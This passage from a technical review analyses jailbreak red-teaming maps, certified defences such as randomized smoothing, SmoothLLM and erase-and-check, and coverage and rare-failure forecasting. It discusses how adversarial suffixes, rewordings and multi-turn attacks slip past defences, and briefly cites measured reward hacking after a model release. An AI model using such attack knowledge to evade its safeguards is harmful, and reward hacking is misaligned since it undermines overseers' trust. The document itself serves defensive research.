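A score of 0.50 can then arise in two ways. In the first, neither judge votes "unsafe" but both report a probability of 1, perhaps as their confidence that the answer is safe. In the second, one judge rates the answer as certainly harmful and the other rates it as certainly safe.

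In the first case, GPT-5-Mini is robust, but its average of 0.47 does not measure moderate harm. Bhatt and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30, which would then count safe answers as failures. In the second case, the judges disagree in most of the grid, and GPT-5-Mini could be much more vulnerable than its map suggests. The judges' separate votes would show which case is correct.

A smaller study shows more clearly how a judge can create a flat map. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) ran MAP-Elites on four models and filled 36 of the grid's 216 cells. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8 with different combinations of strategy and encoding, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never exceeded 0.4. The judge looked for stock refusal phrases and could give only scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 or 1, with 0.4 for any ambiguous answer. Claude's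 uniform score shows only that its answers fell into one band, and they may have differed in how close they were to compliance.

The other oddity in Munshi and colleagues' tables is certainly an error. They list 173 harmful cells for the suffix search on Llama-3-8B, but the listed coverage of 7.20% is only 45 cells. For the same method on GPT-OSS-20B, they list a coverage of 34.72% (217 cells) and no harmful cells. Swapping the two coverage figures would make both entries possible, but the paper's text repeats the 7.20%. The mistake affects a comparison method, not the three main maps.

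### Measuring a rate in every cell

A better map would sample many prompts in each cell, without favouring the harmful ones, and several answers to each prompt. Researchers could then split the variance of the failure probability into variance between the cells' averages and variance within cells, much as they can for augmentations.

If most of the variance lies between cells, and neighbouring cells have similar averages, the chosen traits mark out real regions. If most of it lies within cells, prompts with the same traits behave differently, and the traits don't capture whatever decides the outcome. Testing twenty prompts per cell would easily distinguish a model that fails on 90% of them from one that fails on 7%. A map of elites cannot show that difference.

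In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) kept many prompts in each cell and compared the attack success rate of each cell's top-scoring prompt with that of its median prompt. Averaged over six datasets, the top prompts succeeded more often by 4 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top prompts succeeded 86% of the time and the median prompts 74%. The true gap between the worst prompt and a typical one must be larger, because the search stored only prompts that had scored above 0.6 for harm.

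Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report average rates of unsafe answers rather than worst cases. They tested eight open-weight systems on 24 requests for each of 11 hazards, with and without a fixed set of attacks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. Samvelyan and colleagues had combined risks with attack styles in much the same way and found a working prompt for over 90% of the combinations. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it shows how far a worst case can be from an average. With 24 prompts for each combination of hazard and attack, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a mostly harmful combination from a mostly safe one.

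The most detailed map of this kind covers one narrow subject, messages in which someone justifies the digital abuse of a woman. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chatbots to write such messages. They varied the relationship, the type of abuse, the history of consent and how strongly the victim resisted, and wrote five wordings of the request for each of the 320 combinations.

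Four of the six systems, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, refused fewer than 1% of the 1,600 prompts. This is a wide failure region, since typical prompts failed, not only the worst ones. But it had a border that the grid did not show. When the researchers opened the prompt with a notice that it was being evaluated under an EU directive on violence against women, all six systems refused almost everything.

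The other two systems failed in much smaller areas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 54 prompts (3.4%), mostly about monitoring a partner. Thirty of them concerned a spouse or live-in partner, and only one concerned a stranger. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with 142 prompts (8.9%). These covered more types of abuse but were again concentrated on spouses and long-term partners. Failures on both systems were far from random across the grid.

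It is harder to say whether they were smooth within it. For long-term partners, ChatGPT 5.2 complied with about 61 of the 320 prompts spread over 64 cells. Those failures could fall in as few as 13 cells or as many as 61, so a map of the worst prompt in each cell might show anything from 20% to 95% of the cells as harmful. Of the 142 prompts that worked on ChatGPT, 137 worked again in a new session on the same day and 140 worked a week later, so sampling luck was not the main cause. Either the model failed on whole cells, or it failed reliably on particular wordings but not on close variants. Counting how many of Lyu and colleagues' five wordings worked in each cell could distinguish these patterns.

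## What can be certified under each picture?

Lyu and colleagues could have tested more wordings in each cell, but their results would still not have covered the untested ones. A known Lipschitz constant would extend such results to nearby prompts, but the constants proved for large models are too big to be useful, and the measured ones are only lower bounds. Most certified defences therefore build a new system around the model, and the proof applies to that system rather than the model alone.

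### Averaging over noise

The standard method is *randomized smoothing*, which makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method when it is applied to image classifiers with Gaussian noise.

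Take a classifier with two possible answers, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the classifier gives answer A on a share p_A of the noisy copies, with p_A above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives answer A for every input within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. R is 2.33σ if 99% of the copies agree, 1.28σ if 90% do, and zero if they split evenly.

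The proof looks for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This does the most damage if the region of answer A ends at a flat border at right angles to δ. For that worst classifier, the share of copies with answer A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ),

which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than R.

The classifier doesn't have to be smooth, because averaging over noise smooths any function. Later work cited by Cohen and colleagues implies that the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.4/σ. Even the coin-toss prompts from the start of this report would have a smooth average, although their certified radius would be close to zero.

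Smoothing's effect on a jailbreak depends on the width of the jailbreak's failure region relative to the noise. If the region is thin, nearly all the noisy copies land outside it, so the majority answer is safe. Deep in a wide region, most of the copies also get harmful answers, so the majority answer is still harmful, and the theorem guarantees that it stays harmful for some distance in every direction.

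Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at the noise level that was best for the smaller radius and 44% at the level for the larger one. Having to estimate p_A from samples also limits the radius. If 100 noisy copies all agree, p_A is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is still only 3.8σ.

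### Why Gaussian noise doesn't suit text

A defender could add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, but an ordinary model could hardly recognise any word through the amount needed. To cover the replacement of one token by another at distance D, R must be larger than D. If 99% of the copies agree, σ must be at least 0.43D. Each embedding in the smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 numbers, so the noise vector has a typical length of 64σ, or about 27 times the distance between the two tokens.

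Defences for text therefore use random edits, such as changed characters or hidden tokens. These need their own proofs.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

The best-known method of this kind comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and replace a fixed share of the characters in each, at random positions, with random characters.
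2. Get the model's answer to every copy and have a judge label it.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise return a safe one.

Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of an adversarial suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2. They turned this fragility into an assumption that suffixes are *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and works whenever fewer do.

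The certificate follows by counting. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let each copy change M characters. The number X of changes that land in the suffix has the distribution

Pr[X = i] = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A copy is safe if X is at least k, so each copy is safe with probability α = Pr[X ≥ k]. (This ignores the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.) The defence returns a safe answer if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

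Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), with the sum running from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common. With ten copies, the defence works more than 99.9% of the time when α is 0.9, but only 15% of the time when α is 0.3. A persuasive story that still makes sense with typos would probably have a low α, so the vote would let it through more reliably than a single copy would. SmoothLLM therefore helps if vulnerability is erratic under edit distance, with failure regions only a few characters wide, but fails if those regions are wide.

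Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian certificate covers every input within a radius of a given input, whereas the SmoothLLM certificate covers only k-unstable attacks. It therefore gives no guarantee against a suffix that still works after typos. Robey and colleagues report that the defence resisted suffix attacks adapted to it in tests, but their proof does not guarantee this. They also report a modest loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

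### Attacks that fade instead of breaking

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found no sharp cut-off. As they changed more characters, the success rate fell roughly exponentially towards a floor above zero:

success rate after i changes ≈ a · e^(−bi) + c.

For suffix attacks on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the fitted values were a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. An exponential curve makes sense if the attack depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same chance of hitting one. The value of b implies that this chance is about 31%. When the changes formed a single block, b was 0.112, which implies a chance of about 11%.

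The success rate of PAIR's model-written rewordings fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher level. So the failure regions around reworded requests seem wider, measured by edit distance, than those around meaningless suffixes.

To allow for gradual decline, Kumarappan and Mehrotra call a suffix *(k, ε)-unstable* if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed. The chance that one copy is safe is then at least

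(1 − ε) · Pr[X ≥ k].

The worked example has a prompt of 240 characters, a suffix of 100, and 24 changed characters per copy. The target is for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time, with ε set to 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 0.05 at k = 6. On average, ten of the 24 changes land in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 0.978. The bound for one copy is therefore 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93.

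A single copy falls just short of the target. With three copies, at least two must be safe, and the probability of that is α²(3 − 2α), or 98.6%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, but three are enough by their own formula. Two would also be enough, since a tie counts as safe.

The value of ε is less certain than this arithmetic. The fitted curve starts at about 31% with no changes, so it apparently includes attacks that never worked. Among those that did work, about 14% would survive six changes, rather than 5%. This barely lowers the figure for a single copy, because most copies change more than six characters of the suffix. If we average the curve over all copies, about 92.5% of them are still safe against an attack that originally worked.

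Voting is a bigger problem, because the formula requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose that 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but adding more votes won't stop the suffixes that never fail, so the defence can stop at most 95% of the attacks. Such suffixes may account for part of the floor in the fitted curve.

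The random changes can also be rewordings instead of character edits. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses a vote over rewrites that preserve a prompt's meaning, and reports a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than earlier defences on three models. This vote, too, helps only against attacks that most rewordings break. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides a general analysis that can be used to evaluate any defence of this type.

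### Checking every shortened prompt

Erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), needs no assumption about how fragile attacks are. It defends against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to a harmful request. It tries every deletion of up to d tokens that could undo the attacker's additions, and runs a safety filter on each result and on the full prompt. If the filter flags any of them, the defence rejects the prompt.

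If up to d tokens are added to a request, one of the shortened prompts is the original request. The defence therefore rejects every such version if the filter flags the original on its own. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the model's failure regions, because the defence never uses the result for one prompt to predict the result for another.

The method needs many more checks when the attacker has more freedom to place tokens. Covering an added suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, a 100-token prompt requires 1,811. If the attacker can scatter just three tokens through the prompt, the same length requires 166,751. Running time is the method's main limitation, according to the paper.

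More checks also produce more false alarms, and the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as d grows. If each check independently had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe text, 21 checks would reject 19% of safe prompts. The real figure would be lower, since the shortened prompts overlap and the filter tends to make the same mistake on several of them. The guarantee also doesn't cover rewording, because a request recast as fiction contains no plain harmful request for the deletions to uncover.

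### Hiding tokens at random

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of a prompt, but never the chat template. They then take a vote across the copies on whether the model refuses or complies. Models handle such incomplete prompts badly, so the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts with hidden tokens.

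This defence aims for a guarantee that covers every prompt within a given number of token changes, with no assumption about fragility. Let the user's message have n tokens, of which each copy shows k. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the share of copies that show none of them is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The attack can't affect these copies. At worst, it turns every other copy from refusal to compliance. If p_A is the share of copies that refuse before the attack and p_B the share that comply, refusal still wins the vote when

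p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The left side is at most 1, so ρ must be greater than one half. The certificate can therefore cover even one changed token only if each copy shows fewer than half of the tokens.

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states a weaker one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, and they recommend showing 70% of the tokens. The weaker condition is wrong, and a model that refuses every prompt unless it contains one particular token is a counterexample. Without that token, the model refuses every copy. If the attacker swaps it in, 70% of the copies contain it, so a single change switches the majority vote to compliance.

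The table compares the radii Cheng and colleagues report with the largest number of changes their proof supports for a 100-token message. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Most changes the proof supports | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
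| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

A valid guarantee covering three changed tokens lowers the MMLU score by about 20 points. No setting in the table covers a 20-token suffix, the length Munshi and colleagues used in their suffix attacks.

The defence may still work well in practice, because the error affects the proof and not the measurements. With 70% of the tokens shown, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same tests, SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate to 3.5% and accuracy to 74.3%. Erase-and-check reduced them to 12.4% and 88.5% respectively, and took about five times as long to answer as the undefended model. The comparison is rough, since the paper's text and tables disagree in several places. For example, SmoothLLM's certified accuracy for one changed token is 37.8% in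 the text and 72.1% in the table.

### Bounds for whole conversations

An attacker who can hold a conversation gets several chances and can build on earlier answers. If the model stays safe in each turn with probability at least p whatever the attacker does within the allowed limits, it stays safe for all k turns with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

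Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, try to improve on it in two ways. First, they represent the state of a conversation as a sentence embedding and group similar states into clusters, with separate bounds for staying in a cluster and for moving to another. Second, they define *persistence*. A model has persistence β if, in every turn, the conversation has a probability of at least β of staying safe and keeping a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least β^k.

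The next table shows some of their results for ten turns. The last column gives the share of conversations that stayed safe under an attack that gradually escalates its requests.

| Model | p^k | Reported bound | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |

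At five turns, the reported bound for GPT-4o is 0.55.

The claimed improvement from persistence can't be right. Every turn that stays safe and keeps its distance is also a turn that stays safe, so β can't exceed the true worst-case p, and β^k can't exceed p^k. The formula that combines persistence with clusters equals the cluster bound multiplied by extra factors of β, so it can't exceed the cluster bound. Yet for Llama 2 at five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for clusters alone. These gains must come from how they estimated the parameters. They used sampling, so the bounds are themselves estimates.

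The guarantee is also narrow, since it covers only attackers who stay within a few character edits of a reference message (five in the main experiments). The escalating attack goes well beyond this limit, so the measured rates in the table aren't evidence for or against the bound. The method doesn't make a model less useful, because it audits the model without changing it, and it takes about 2.5 hours on one GPU for an open model. But with a bound of 0.32, GPT-4o could still fail in up to 68% of ten-turn conversations.

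Smoothness would help this certificate more than the others. Liu and colleagues prove that persistence follows from Lipschitz constants if one turn always moves the conversation's state by less than its distance from the unsafe region. They acknowledge that this condition fails in many practical settings, where the proved β is zero.

### No perfect continuous rewriter

The certificates above all involve voting, rejecting prompts or measuring risk. A defence could instead rewrite each prompt before the model reads it, and Bhatt and colleagues prove a limit on such defences. Let f(x) be the harm score of prompt x, and call a prompt safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A rewriter D replaces x with D(x). One would like it to have these properties:

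- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is below τ for every x.

The theorem, which they call the defense trilemma, is that no rewriter has all three if f is continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected. A connected space is in one piece, like a line or a square. The proof uses *closed* sets, which contain every point that their members approach, and goes as follows:

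1. The points that D leaves unchanged form a closed set. If unchanged points approach z, their rewrites approach D(z) by continuity. But these rewrites are the points themselves, which approach z, so D(z) = z.
2. This set contains all the safe points, so it also contains every point that safe points approach.
3. The safe points form an open set, because f is continuous and a slightly different point is still below τ. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe set is neither of these, so it isn't closed.
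4. Some point z outside the safe set must therefore be approached by safe points. Its score can't be above τ, because the scores approaching it are below τ, and it can't be below τ, because z isn't safe. So f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D leaves z unchanged. Its score after rewriting is still τ, so D is not complete.

For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The rewriter must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so if it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. A rewriter that maps every prompt at or above 0.5 to 0 would be complete, but discontinuous at 0.5.

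Bhatt and colleagues had the proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on its premises. Even when the premises hold, the theorem guarantees only a point whose harm score is exactly at the threshold τ. If the harm score is the failure probability and τ is 1%, that point is a prompt on which the model fails 1% of the time.

A second theorem guarantees that a whole region stays above the threshold, but it requires harm to rise from z faster than ℓ(K + 1). Here K is the Lipschitz constant of the rewriter, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which harm changes along the moves the rewriter makes. The condition can hold only if harm changes faster in some other direction than it does along those moves.

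### Do the premises apply to real prompts?

Real prompts don't form a connected space, because each one is an isolated point under edit distance. Any rewriter is therefore continuous, and the three requirements no longer conflict. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which a rewriter that sends both to the safe prompt satisfies all three requirements.

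They respond by applying the theorem to a continuous function drawn through the tested scores. But the point z that the theorem guarantees may then lie between prompts, so no user could enter it.

They also prove a version for finite sets. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must rewrite two different prompts to the same prompt. This is hardly a drawback, since a rewriter could simply turn every dangerous request into one harmless question. The only loss is that attacks can't be identified after the rewriting, so any logging has to happen before it.

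Defenses that refuse prompts also fall outside the theorem. It covers only systems that pass some rewritten prompt to the model, and Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and changes to the model's training. Erase-and-check rejects prompts, so the theorem doesn't restrict it.

Their own experiments include a defence that escapes. On a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 66 unsafe cells, they simulated rewriters that move unsafe cells towards safe ones in discontinuous jumps. With jumps of one grid step, 55 cells remained unsafe; with up to five steps, three did; and with up to eight, none did. The simulation moved points on the map without rewriting any prompts, so it doesn't show whether a real rewriter could do this without changing what users ask for.

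The experiments support the theorem less strongly than they appear to. In three of them, the "defence" left every prompt unchanged, so the theorem's prediction that all the unsafe cells would stay unsafe was true by definition. A less trivial test used a smooth rewriter that moved points almost exactly along the contour lines of harm, which changed their harm very little. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others.

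### The persistence test on Llama-3-8B

Munshi and colleagues tested the idea on a real model by placing three defences in front of Llama-3-8B and repeating their search for failures. One defence filtered out text that a language model finds improbable, one paraphrased each prompt, and one rewrote prompts according to a set of principles (a "constitutional" rewriter). They compared the results with the bound

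f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · dist(x, Z),

where Z is the set of safe prompts, dist(x, Z) is the distance from x to that set, and τ is 0.5. They found no violations and concluded that continuous defences can reshape failure regions but not eliminate them.

The bound was nearly impossible to violate. The researchers estimated L at 6.75 and K at 13.14 to 22.95, so L · K is between 89 and 155. With those values, the bound falls below zero at a distance of 0.003 to 0.006 from the safe set. Harm scores are never negative, so beyond that distance every possible result satisfies the bound. Neighbouring cells on the grid are 0.04 apart, and at that distance the bound is already between −3 and −6. Finding no violations is therefore weak support for the theory, since a defence that removed every failure would have passed the same test in nearly every cell.

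Persistence itself requires a stricter condition, and the evidence does not show that it holds. Munshi and colleagues write the condition as G > ℓ(K + 1) and estimate G at 0.375. With their values of K, ℓ would have to be below about 0.03 for the condition to hold. They report no ℓ for these defences, and Bhatt and colleagues estimated values of about 1 for other rewriters. Munshi and colleagues also define G as the height of a failure region above the threshold, but the theorem needs a slope, which is how Bhatt and colleagues define it.

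The three defences also probably don't meet the premises. A filter that blocks prompts is discontinuous at its cut-off, and a paraphraser changes safe prompts as well as unsafe ones.

The maps before and after each defence are more informative than the bound.

| Defence | Grid cells filled | Filled cells that were harmful | Originally harmful cells that stayed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 93.9% | – |
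| Improbable-text filter | 52.6% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphraser | 50.9% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Constitutional rewriter | 18.7% | 91.5% | 27.3% |

The harmful share of filled cells barely changed, which Munshi and colleagues emphasise as a sign that the failures persist, but that share leaves out the cells that became empty. With the constitutional rewriter, only about 101 of the 370 originally harmful cells stayed harmful. The new search may have missed some of the others, and each remaining cell needs only one harmful prompt to count. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the originally harmful cells were lost when the researchers used a rewriter they treat as continuous.

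## What can coverage-based red-teaming establish?

Few deployed models come with a certificate, so most claims about their resistance to jailbreaks rest on testing. Testers can try only a tiny part of the prompt space, and some report *coverage*, the share of a defined prompt space that their tests have reached. If the tests find no jailbreaks, how much testers can infer about the untested prompts depends on how jailbreaks are distributed across the space.

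### Three ways to count coverage

The simplest measure uses a taxonomy, which is a list of kinds of harm or kinds of attack. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count a category as covered once their search has found at least one failure in it:

coverage = (categories with a failure found) / (all categories).

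A red-teaming search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, with at least one in each of the six categories. This counts as complete coverage, but six successful prompts, one per category, would have given the same score.

Coverage can also be defined in embedding space, where a tester chooses a radius and counts every point within that radius of a test as covered. The fraction of the space covered is hard to calculate because nobody knows which part of the space real prompts could occupy. Researchers therefore tend to measure how spread out their prompts are. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) groups the embeddings of 1,000 successful prompts into clusters and counts the topics, but a widely spread set of prompts can still leave a large region untested.

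In a behaviour grid, like the maps of Munshi and colleagues, coverage has a clear denominator because it is the share of all cells that are filled. But one prompt is enough to fill a cell, whatever other prompts could belong in it.

Many published scores count the areas where a search found failures, rather than all the areas it tested. Hu and colleagues note that such a score rises if the attack gets better or the model gets less safe. It is zero for a model that refuses everything, however thorough the search. To support a claim of safety, researchers need to know what share of the space they tested without finding a failure.

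### From a clean test to its neighbours

Coverage supports a claim about untested prompts only if a clean test says something about the prompts around it. If the harm score has Lipschitz constant L and a prompt scores m below the threshold, then every prompt within

r = m / L

is also below the threshold.

Munshi and colleagues estimated L at 6.75 for the harm score of Llama-3-8B on their trait grid. With a threshold of 0.5, a test that scores 0 has a margin of 0.5, so it clears every point within a radius of 0.5/6.75, or 0.074. The largest square that fits in a disc of that radius has sides of 0.105 and an area of 0.011. Covering a unit square therefore takes about 91 tests, or 100 in a 10-by-10 grid.

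The same construction in d dimensions needs about

N = (L√d / 2m)^d

tests, which grows very fast:

| Dimensions | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 91 |
| 3 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 780,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹³ |

In ten dimensions, balls of this radius have so little volume that the tester would need at least 79 billion of them even if none overlapped. A more efficient arrangement therefore would not make coverage practical.

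These figures are also optimistic because they assume that every test scores exactly 0. If the tests scored 0.3, still below the threshold, the square would need about 570. The measured L is a lower bound too. With the slope of 23.63 that Bhatt and colleagues found on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the square would need about 1,100 tests even if they all scored 0.

Smoothness therefore helps only if few dimensions matter and the tester knows which ones. A map of two traits takes few tests to cover, but finding a disc on it safe shows that the prompts there are safe only if those traits largely determine the outcome. The model's activations are a more plausible space, and Reblitz-Richardson estimated that they use 8 to 15 dimensions just before the answer. Covering eight dimensions would take about 18 billion tests, with the same L and a cube of the same size.

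A tester who gives up the guarantee can still use nearby results to predict where failures are likely, as Broadwater and Broadwater did. Those predictions help the tester decide what to test next, but they don't show that any untested input is safe.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

If failures may be erratic, a tester can drop the assumption about neighbours and draw prompts at random from a distribution described in advance, such as last month's user traffic. Suppose that a random prompt from this distribution gets a harmful answer with probability q. The chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

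(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. After 300 clean tests, the tester can put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. An upper bound of one in a million requires 3 million clean tests.

The bound holds in any number of dimensions and for any arrangement of failures, but dependence between tests and harmful answers missed by the judge can weaken it. Three hundred tests made of 25 rewordings of 12 requests are not 300 independent draws, and in Heverin's data the rewordings that succeeded came from a minority of the prompts. A judge that catches only 90% of harmful answers raises the bound to 3.3/n.

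The answers must also come from the sampling settings that users get. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open models with greedy decoding and got no harmful answers from any of them. They then explored likely alternatives, following up to two tokens at each of eight steps, and added up the probability of the branches that a judge called harmful. The total was 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. A judge that sees only eight tokens can do little more than detect the beginning of compliance, but across a set of jailbreak templates, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.73 with the rate of harmful answers in independent samples. Finding no harmful answers in 100 greedy responses bounds the failure rate at 3% for greedy decoding only, so the rate under sampling has to be measured separately.

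The bound also doesn't cover an adversary who searches for jailbreaks. A suffix found by the method of Zou and colleagues may work on most harmful requests, but no ordinary user will type it, so it adds practically nothing to q. Even a billion clean conversations would not rule out such a suffix.

### Testing on real traffic

OpenAI has tried this approach. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Graders measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the team compared these rates with the rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

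When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with tests built from troublesome past prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. Its estimates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for a form of reward hacking that was 21 times more common after release than predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 answers instead of 1.7).

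Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5, so the shift in what users asked between one model and the next mattered less than one might expect.

Williams and colleagues argue that sampling real traffic replaces the problem of coverage with those of collecting enough conversations and recognising misbehaviour in them. They wanted to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of the traffic. By the 3/n rule, ruling out misbehaviour at that rate takes about 100,000 conversations, provided the auditor recognises it. The claim covers only the traffic they sampled, which excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

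### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A clean sample gives an upper bound, but the failure probabilities of the tested prompts contain more information than a row of refusals. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n

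−log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n.

−log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If Q is 0.001 for 100 prompts and 0.01 for 1,000, then −log Q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives 3.1 and 2.0, or failure probabilities of about 0.05 at 10,000 prompts and 0.13 at 100,000. The method fits the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

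Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they predicted from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

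The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so these large ratios mostly involve tiny probabilities.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

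All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say that adversaries may adapt to the model, but they did not test adaptation. Their "100,000 jailbreak attempts" are all draws from one fixed attacker.

Several successors from 2026 make the inputs to such forecasts more precise. Angell and colleagues draw answers from a version of the model that they have steered towards compliance, then correct for the steering. If p(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the real model and s(y | x) its probability under the steered one, the estimate is

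p(x) ≈ the average of p(y | x) / s(y | x), counting safe answers as zero.

This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It can estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. But it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates the probability of single rare events by searching activation space, and presents its results as possible inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

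Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst failure probability among unseen prompts, and report that the predictions were reliable. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% for estimation and 70% for testing, so nearly every request would have wordings in both parts. The test is therefore stronger evidence for forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests than for forecasts about new requests.

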